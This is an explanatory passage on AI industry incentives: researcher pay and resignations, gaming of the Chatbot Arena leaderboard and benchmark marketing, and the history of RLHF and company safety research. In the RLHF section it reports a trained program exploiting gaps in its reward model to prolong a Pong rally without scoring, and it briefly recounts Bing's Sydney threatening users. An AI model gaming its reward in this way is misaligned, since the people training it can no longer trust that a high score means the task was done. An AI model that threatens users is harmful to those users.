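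O'Callahan's case is less dramatic, but he left a better record of how he reached his decision. In November 2025, while still working for Google DeepMind, he wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025) that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity and that he thought about resigning almost every day. He stayed because he thought his work was far removed from improving AI's capabilities. Ten months later he resigned, explaining that his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper.

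In his resignation letter, as quoted in Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, he said he had enjoyed "being paid handsomely to solve fun puzzles". Pay and interesting problems are two of the common explanations for capabilities work. He wrote that he had found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that would not speed up AI. He expected his departure to make very little difference because so many others were working towards the same goal, but he thought even a small effect counted. His Christian faith was also part of the reason he left. 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese report on his departure, quotes him as saying that a follower of Jesus should not ignore the consequences of his work.

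O'Callahan said the timing had nothing to do with Coxon. He had planned for a while to leave before a backpacking trip with friends. A resignation usually has several causes, and a public letter may emphasise the one that reflects best on the writer. But O'Callahan's stated reason is convincing because he had expressed the same fears in an earlier post, when leaving was only a possibility.

These cases show that money doesn't settle the matter for everyone, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Financial Express names five other people who recently left AI companies over similar concerns. It also reports that more than 1,300 employees of such companies signed an open letter in July called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories who stayed may believe they can do more good from inside, may need the income, or may not think that supporting a slower pace obliges them to leave.

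High pay can also make leaving easier. A researcher with a large unvested grant loses a lot by resigning, but one who has sold several years' worth of shares can afford to take a long break or work for a charity. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their stock. Determining which effect is stronger would require comparing researchers who resigned with similar colleagues who stayed.

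### Does pay change what people believe?

Money may affect researchers' opinions as well as their choice of job. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous but is paid to improve it has an uncomfortable conflict between belief and behaviour, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. They can resign, tolerate the discomfort, or come to believe that the danger is smaller. If many change their beliefs in this way without noticing, AI researchers' statements about risk are less trustworthy than their expertise suggests.

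O'Callahan's 2025 post contains some evidence for part of this. During a three-week trip to several Google DeepMind offices, he asked colleagues about the dangers of AI. They generally doubted that human-level AI would be good for humanity, and he met nobody strongly confident of avoiding disaster. But no one raised the subject before he did. He thought daily life pushed such beliefs into the background, where it was tempting to ignore them.

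O'Callahan's colleagues mainly defended their work by saying "if we don't do it, someone else will, and we'll probably do it better". This suggests that pay, if it affects beliefs at all, may affect what people think about their own contribution more than what they think about AI. People can more easily stay in a well-paid job while believing that AI is dangerous than while believing that their own work makes it more dangerous. The defence could also be true. O'Callahan does not say how many people he spoke to, he chose them himself, and they may have agreed with him partly out of politeness.

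Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger responded to the resignation by saying publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Anthropic was still paying him when he said this. But because he works in safety, believing in the danger gives him no reason to doubt the value of his work. A similar statement from someone in pretraining would be stronger evidence.

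Some critics suspect the opposite bias, that employees exaggerate the danger to make their companies look powerful and raise the share price. Coxon denies this and says that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. O'Callahan also saw no firm evidence of it. The newsletter thezvi says that companies discourage staff from discussing the danger, mainly through cultural pressure, and argues that they would be unlikely to do so if they were using fear as marketing. If that is right, public statements, whether alarmed or calm, are a poor guide to what current employees believe.

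Comparing employees with outsiders would not settle the question, because the people who worry most may leave or never join. If three people on a team of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other seven put it at 10%, the average is 22%. If the three leave, the average falls to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. O'Callahan had heard that some of the strongest critics had left his company.

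A better test would follow the same people over time and ask them anonymously. Researchers could survey applicants before they received job offers and again a year later, comparing those who joined with those who narrowly missed a place:

effect of joining = change among those who joined − change among those who did not

If the average estimate of risk fell from 20% to 14% among those who joined and from 20% to 18% among the others, the effect would be −4 points. That would reflect more than pay, since new employees also learn things outsiders don't know and spend all day with colleagues who share certain views. To isolate the effect of money, the survey could compare people in similar jobs at the same company who hold very different amounts of equity by chance, for example because they joined shortly before or after a jump in the share price.

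The stock market listings that Leicht expects would provide another opportunity. Employees who sell most of their shares would have less to lose if their company's prospects worsened, so if their holdings had been making them optimistic, they should become more worried than those who keep their shares. A survey would have to ask people about the danger before they decide whether to sell, because someone who is already worried may sell for that reason. It should also ask separately about AI in general, the respondent's employer and the respondent's own work, since O'Callahan's conversations suggest that the answers would differ.

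### Money for safety

Safety research can also pay well. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, says that in San Francisco, Washington or London, worrying about AI professionally can be "a very-well-paid career". The pay may not match Meta's largest offers, but very few capabilities researchers receive those either. Most people are choosing between two good salaries, so interest in the work and which jobs are available could easily matter more than the difference in pay.

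In China, the alternative to capabilities work is often no job in AI, or at least none in safety. The newsletter's author met many talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on safety full-time, but there was almost nowhere to do so apart from underfunded doctoral places and a handful of posts. Graduates who cared about AI risk were still expected to get a "real" job eventually. This is one observer's experience, but it fits the low share of safety articles in Chinese AI research.

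China's charity rules partly explain the shortage. The country has hundreds of billionaires, but a 2016 law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and encourages gifts to established causes, so health and education receive more than 60% of donations. Another law from the same year requires foreign charities to register or work through an approved Chinese partner, so a foreign donor could not simply send money to create safety jobs in Beijing. Many Chinese non-profits had received 80–90% of their money from abroad, but within a few years about the same proportion came from inside China.

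Most Chinese safety work therefore takes place in state-backed institutions that also have other duties. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, but it also develops a family of language models. Some companies are trying to sell safety as a service. The comparison with the West supports the view that money affects what people work on, even without nine-figure offers, because people can only take safety jobs that someone funds.

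Some of the money for new safety jobs may come from capabilities work. ChinaTalk predicts that Western donations will rise well above $1 billion within a year as Anthropic and OpenAI go public and their employees give away part of their gains. Safety funders and AI companies already overlap. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk, now works at Anthropic.

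A researcher could therefore take a capabilities job partly to fund safety work. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how much the job speeds up AI development and how well the recipients spend the donation, neither of which the donor can easily measure. Funding safety this way also ties it to the value of the AI companies, so donors would have less to give if share prices fell.

Leicht, writing about political advocacy in Washington, thinks the immediate difficulty will be finding enough organisations to fund. Only a few groups there are ready to use large donations, and most of them use similar tactics. New donors could overwhelm those groups with money and provoke a backlash, or they could keep the money until there are more groups to choose from.

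## Chatbot Arena and scores as advertising

Companies also use benchmark scores to sell their models. Few customers can test a dozen chatbots, and "first place" is easy to put in a headline. The most important ranking for this purpose was Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley helped start in 2023. It is now a company that sells services to the developers it ranks.

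### How votes become a rating

A visitor to the website types any prompt and receives answers from two models, shown only as A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as "A is better," "B is better," "tie," and "both are bad." The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that visitors can't favor a model because of its brand.

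*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Arena asked for comparisons because thousands of strangers would never agree on a marking scheme. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. Their conversations were in more than 100 languages, although 77% were in English. The paper also reports that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

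Counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams. It gives every model a rating *R*, and the ratings imply a probability for each result:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Only the gaps between ratings matter. If A has 1,400 points and B has 1,300, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and A should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of their contests. With a gap of 10 points, A should win 51.4%, an advantage no ordinary user would notice but one that could separate first place from second.

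### Llama 4

In early April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on the Arena. People who tried Maverick were puzzled because it seemed worse than some models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely explanation was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it gave users.

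The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the ordinary version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. By September the leaderboard policy of the organisation, then called LMArena, allowed only generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later went further, telling an interviewer that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Branford and Kraft. He had left Meta by then, but the Arena's statement supports his claim for at least one benchmark. Nobody had to fake votes, because people did prefer the chattier version, but a developer who chose Llama 4 for its ranking got a different model from the one people had voted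 for.

### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

About three weeks after the release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a larger criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that companies were testing in private, they also ran a program that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked each pair of models, "Who are you?" The program then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie to avoid disturbing the ranking.

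"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, but none from a university laboratory. Meta's total was 43 including the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. A company could test many versions, publish the one that voters liked best, and never disclose the other scores.

Luck alone inflates the best of several scores, which can put a worse model ahead of a better one. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300, and a short test is equally likely to rate each version 10 points too low, exactly right or 10 points too high. The chance that none of the ten comes out too high is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%, so the company can almost always publish a score of 1,310. If a rival takes the same test with a single version of a slightly better model, with a true rating of 1,305, the better model will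 finish second about two-thirds of the time, compared with a third of the time if each company had tested only one version.

The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 versions. If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the versions' scores, and the second about 65. Arena replied that the researchers had simply chosen the spread. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as new votes arrive.

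A rough calculation supports the Arena's figure as an estimate of how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions should score about 14 points too high. But a company's versions usually aren't equally good. One may be chattier or use more formatting, and if voters like that, its advantage is real and new votes won't remove it. The operators said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is reasonable if voters prefer the answers most useful to them, but less reassuring if a confident tone can win a vote for a wrong answer.

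Singh and colleagues also ran their own test, entering two copies of one small model without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The Arena is right, but so are the researchers, because noise alone was enough to move a model past four competitors. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine others in between. Two pairs are too few to estimate a typical gain.

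Another complaint was that companies with more models on the site learn more about what visitors ask, because each contest sends the visitor's prompt to the companies whose models are competing. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while it gained little on other tasks. The Arena's operators pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by another AI model rather than by human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can train a model for Arena-style questions, but not how many places the model would gain on the real leaderboard.

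Some of the argument was about fairness between companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than commercial ones. They called the private testing an unstated policy. The Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It also said it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

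The Arena promised to mark a new model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to limit how many versions a developer could test at a time, to three for example, and to publish every score. The provisional label helps with the problem of lucky scores, at least for readers who notice it, but buyers still can't learn from it how many versions a company tried or what it changed to please the voters.

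### The Arena becomes a business

Grants and donations paid for the Arena at first, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 affair. In a post about its first funding, LMArena promised to "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". In September 2025 it began selling evaluations, which give developers a detailed analysis of how the site's users respond to their models.

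The business grew quickly. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $150 million and that its valuation had tripled in about eight months, to $1.7 billion. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at $30 million in December and $100 million by June. Customers pay for what they use, so the June figure projects a recent rate of spending over a full year, and contracts don't guarantee that income. In autumn 2026 the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*. It has also added a ranking for alignment.

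Some of the Arena's customers are therefore companies it ranks, a conflict of interest that TechCrunch pointed out in the headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The conflict does not prove that payments have changed any rating, and the Arena has a commercial reason to stay honest, because customers would have no use for a ranking that nobody believed. But that gives it a reason to protect its reputation, and practices that outsiders cannot see, such as private testing, may do its reputation little damage for years.

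Paid evaluations also make it easier to optimise for the ranking. A developer can now buy a report on where voters disliked its model and fix those weaknesses before the next release. This may give customers a better product, but it also means the organisation running the test earns money by helping companies do well on it.

### Scores in launch announcements

The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, and TechCrunch adds that the rankings influence funding and press coverage. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think Google could hardly have managed this without testing several versions at once. A company can announce even a one-day lead, though such a lead is no use to a customer choosing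 software for the next year.

Companies also choose which tests to announce and how to run them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on unfamiliar games without instructions. The model plays through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game, stores what it has learned and sends back its moves. In September 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own method of managing what the model keeps in view during a game.

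OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true of the second result. That result may be more relevant to a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's software, since it describes the product they are buying. But it cannot be fairly compared with a rival's score on the standard harness, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Readers could see the difference only because the foundation ran both tests and published both numbers.

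A company may also fund the benchmark it advertises. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it advertised the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, that the two organisations had agreed to keep this secret until the launch, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. A secret sponsor can still get an honest score, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they argue that such an arrangement invalidates the very idea of evaluation. But buyers could not take the sponsor's interest into account when they did not know about it.

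Companies sometimes abandon a benchmark they once advertised. OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks in 2026 after auditing them. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software projects. Models try to fix the code, and tests check the result. In February OpenAI said that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It had also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

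That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model could write correct code every time and still lose up to 16 points, while a model that had memorized the published solutions might not. Near the top of the leaderboard, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorization. A company has an obvious motive to retire a test on which it can no longer stand out, but this decision has independent support from Epoch AI, which rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

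### Scores in dollars and jobs

A manager can't tell from a coding score of 80% what a model would save the company. Newer benchmarks are meant to address this by testing models on work that people have been paid to do.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, contains more than 1,400 programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. A model "earns" the fee if its code passes tests written by software engineers. In other jobs, it acts as the manager and must choose the same proposal the human manager chose. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data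 company Scale AI released in October 2025, uses whole freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and small games. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

| Test | Work | Measure | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | More than 1,400 programming jobs | Fees earned, out of $1 million | About $400,000 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them in the public set | Share of work rated as good as an expert's or better | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
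| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | Share of projects a client would accept | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |

The models of 2026 are much stronger than those that received these first scores. On GDPval, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The scores of 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, reported one month apart, differ largely because the two benchmarks use different kinds of work. A GDPval task supplies the background and requires one piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer more than 11 hours, and a single corrupted file can make a project unacceptable. Both scores are for paid work, but a company selling a product would much rather advertise the GDPval score.

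Scoring a benchmark in money also changes what researchers gain by improving a model. Suppose a benchmark has nine jobs worth $100 each and one worth $9,100. A model that does all nine small jobs has completed 90% of the jobs but earned 9% of the money. A team judged by jobs completed can stop there, but a team judged by money earned will work on the expensive job. The benchmark and commercial incentives then align, because the work that would raise the score most is also the work customers pay most for. Researchers can publish the result, and the sales department can show the figure to a finance director.

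The tests are still more than sales material. OpenAI published results from both of its benchmarks even though the best model at release came from its rival Anthropic. The Remote Labor Index had a different purpose. Its creators included Mazeika and Hendrycks, who wrote the guide to capabilities externalities, and governments need to know how much work AI can do to prepare for job losses. But developers can train models to score well on a measure of automation, whatever its creators intended.

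### What buyers and outsiders get

The case for public scores is that companies would make claims about their models anyway. Without the Arena, Meta could still have called Maverick one of the best chatbots in the world, and nobody would have had a common measure to check the claim against. Users noticed the problem because they could compare the ranking with the model they had downloaded. Singh and colleagues could audit the Arena because it had released many of its votes. A good ranking can also help a small developer with no marketing budget show that its model deserves attention.

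These checks depend on someone other than the seller running the test, and on the test measuring what people think it does. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of the ability they tested or didn't define it. A buyer may therefore see a precise score for "reasoning" from a test that nobody has shown to measure it.

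Buyers may also rely on rankings less than the companies assume. Seven of the eight researchers interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew, and one attributed 90% of their use to such recommendations. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed tests, and seven wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs. They were academics at or near one university, so a bank's purchasing department may behave differently. If other buyers also rely on recommendations, a high ranking may help a company mostly through its effect on the press, investors and the enthusiasts whose advice other people follow.

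The evidence that scores influence where effort goes is stronger for companies than for individuals. Meta prepared, submitted and compared dozens of versions for one launch, and tuned at least one to win votes. The staff and computing power this used could have gone to something else, including safety. Nobody seems to have asked the engineers involved whether they cared about the ranking, wanted a better chatbot or were following instructions. An employee whose manager wants first place by launch day will work on the score whatever their own motives.

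## Human feedback training, a safety method that made products better

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between two results to train AI systems. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came from people who worried that AI would pursue the wrong goals. In 2022, it helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, and people who work on AI safety have argued about whether it did more good than harm.

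### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. A video game supplies the reward through its score, but nobody has a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. If a programmer writes a rough one, the robot may find a way to score highly without cooking anything edible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's judgements:

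1. The program acts in its environment. A person watches two short clips of what it did and picks the better one, or calls a tie.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. The program trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward.

All three steps run at the same time, so people keep judging the program's latest behaviour. If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of *r*_A and *r*_B, it predicts:

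probability that the person prefers A = e^(*r*_A) ÷ (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the Arena also uses. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ ln(probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice)

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is then 73%. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so the reward model changes more when the person picks the clip with the lower score. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because even careful raters make mistakes.

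They tested the method mainly with contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared clips a second or two long. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the program did better with human judgements than with the game's own score, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, it never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious scoring formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

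The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25. But the program could exploit gaps in what the reward model had learned. In one set of tests, software replaced the human judges and chose between clips by the game's true score. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

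The paper's introduction gives both a safety motive and a capabilities motive for the work. Communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would help with concerns about misalignment, and doing without a written formula for those objectives would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

Paul Christiano worked on human feedback training mostly for safety reasons. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he writes that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people evaluate what a model does, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected problems when models did things that people couldn't judge. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong later. He wanted to build the basic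 version so that people would start working on its problems.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but an early prototype was disappointing. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to go on to more ambitious methods, finished its first language project in 2019. Some members later began applying the results to OpenAI's products, and this work moved to a separate team.

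OpenAI published the InstructGPT experiment in 2022. It started with GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

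The smaller model was better than GPT-3 at giving people what they asked for, although it did not know more. Customers pay for models that do what they ask, and a model less than a hundredth of the size costs much less to run, so even a company that cared nothing about safety would have wanted this result. The experiment also gave alignment researchers a score that rose visibly when they improved their method, the kind of measure capabilities researchers already had.

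OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and other developers soon adopted the method or variants of it. Anthropic trained its chatbot Claude partly on feedback from an AI model, which judged answers against a written list of principles. In other variants, developers train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. By 2026 developers also relied heavily on automatic rewards for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer or run the code. Human judgements remain useful for qualities that are harder to check, such as tone.

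### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

Christiano published his assessment in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and two years after he left OpenAI. He still thought the early work had been valuable, because researchers cannot easily study the harder problems of alignment until someone has implemented the basic solution. More ambitious proposals reuse the same parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person decides who is right, so the systems still have to learn from costly human judgements.

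He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, and training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, others would have developed it anyway. Safety researchers were also a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be small.

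Christiano also doubted that holding back useful methods would make anyone safer. He thought people would underestimate AI for longer, then rush to invest when they discovered what it could do. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so a slower start followed by a sudden acceleration could leave less time for that work. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and the public would oppose new ones.

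In a footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users by January.

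Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano probably accepted. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly into building more general AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that the method brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. These are guesses by two well-informed people, and nobody can measure the true figure.

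The main disagreement was about whether OpenAI could have made an equally successful chatbot without RLHF. Comparing two of its models partly tests this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement in the newer model. But OpenAI may also have changed other things, including the training data. And because both models learned from human ratings, comparing them shows what the reward model added, not the overall effect of human feedback.

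Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to provide another test in February 2023, when an alter ego called Sydney threatened users. The commenter believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that this had made it commercially unviable, but this relied on an outsider's guess about the training. Another reader replied that Microsoft had probably trained the model badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Bing could also search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it.

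Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, companies might have developed it without safety researchers. Christiano and colleagues cited several earlier groups that had trained programs from human ratings or rankings, so the basic idea was available. A company with a popular chatbot would also have an obvious reason to train on users' opinions of its answers. But the commenter pointed out that before ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. The scepticism Christiano met before 2017 also suggests that other researchers were in no hurry to develop the method.

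It seems very likely that companies would have found the method, perhaps a year or two later. Another commenter argued that this leaves safety researchers with no good defence, because they achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up capabilities if not. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. If his team brought RLHF forward by two years, it also gave people two more years to study how RLHF fails. A shorter head start would have reduced both the harm and the benefit.

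How well people used the extra time matters more. The argument against his work that Christiano found most persuasive was that much of the follow-up research did not succeed on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting at about a hundredth of the model size they turned out to need. Researchers could have spent those years on methods that worked at smaller scales and waited for companies to develop RLHF.

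### The rule against helping capabilities

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed a stricter policy under the name Pragmatic AI Safety. They argued that safety researchers should leave general capabilities work to others, minimize how much their own work advances capabilities as a side effect, and show by measurement that it has not made systems more generally capable. Part of their reasoning was that one careful team that occasionally advances capabilities may do little harm, but if thousands of researchers join the field and work the same way, safety research becomes another source of capabilities progress.

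RLHF shows a weakness in this rule, which measures only the model and so misses effects that come from customers and investors. InstructGPT's advantage came from doing what users asked, and Christiano thought RLHF mainly made systems more useful without adding the kinds of ability most relevant to danger. A test of general knowledge might therefore have shown little change, so RLHF could have passed it and still led to ChatGPT and the investment that followed.

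If the rule were extended to commercial effects, safety researchers would have to avoid anything that made AI more useful, including methods for stopping it from giving false answers. Christiano objected that a community which avoided useful problems might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle to put its ideas into practice. The rule works best for choosing between projects that would reduce risk by similar amounts. If only one of them would also make a product more attractive, the other is the safer choice, provided that someone will pay for it.

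### Which safety work companies choose

Companies prefer safety work that also improves their products. A manager who wants a better chatbot will give staff and computing power to RLHF, while a project with the same safety benefit but no effect on the product has to compete for whatever is left. This can happen without anyone involved caring less about safety. A researcher may propose five ideas to make AI safer and receive support only for the one that customers will notice.

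Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one topic. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, also considers whether research on each topic would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its models more useful.

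| Topic | Papers | Likely effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | Large, because models become more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some, because testers learn how to get more out of models |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could limit what models achieve |
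| Honesty | 3 | Large, because answers become more reliable |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Little, except by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave) | 1 | Little |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Some, as AI agents become common |

Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on control, keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals. The four topics that would do least for a product, or might make it worse, account for only 8 of the 80 papers. They also expected companies to focus on forms of human feedback that were ready to use, like RLHF, rather than speculative ones like debate. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI when part of the RLHF team moved into product work, although debate also had to wait for stronger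 models.

Commercial value does not explain some of the other figures well. Honesty would clearly help sell a model, but only three papers are about it. Interpretability is the second-largest topic, although it benefits products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain them better than the incentives all companies share. Delaney and colleagues also rated usefulness themselves while counting the papers, so the ratings are not an independent test.

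They predicted that safety by design, model organisms and multi-agent safety would progress slowly without outside money. A company may even have a reason to avoid research on model organisms. If it has shown in its own experiments that a model can learn to deceive people, a court may find the company more negligent if one of its models later does so.

A larger count suggests that companies also neglect what happens after a model goes on sale. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. The companies' safety work was mostly about alignment and testing, and they now left research on bias largely to the universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative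 AI dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

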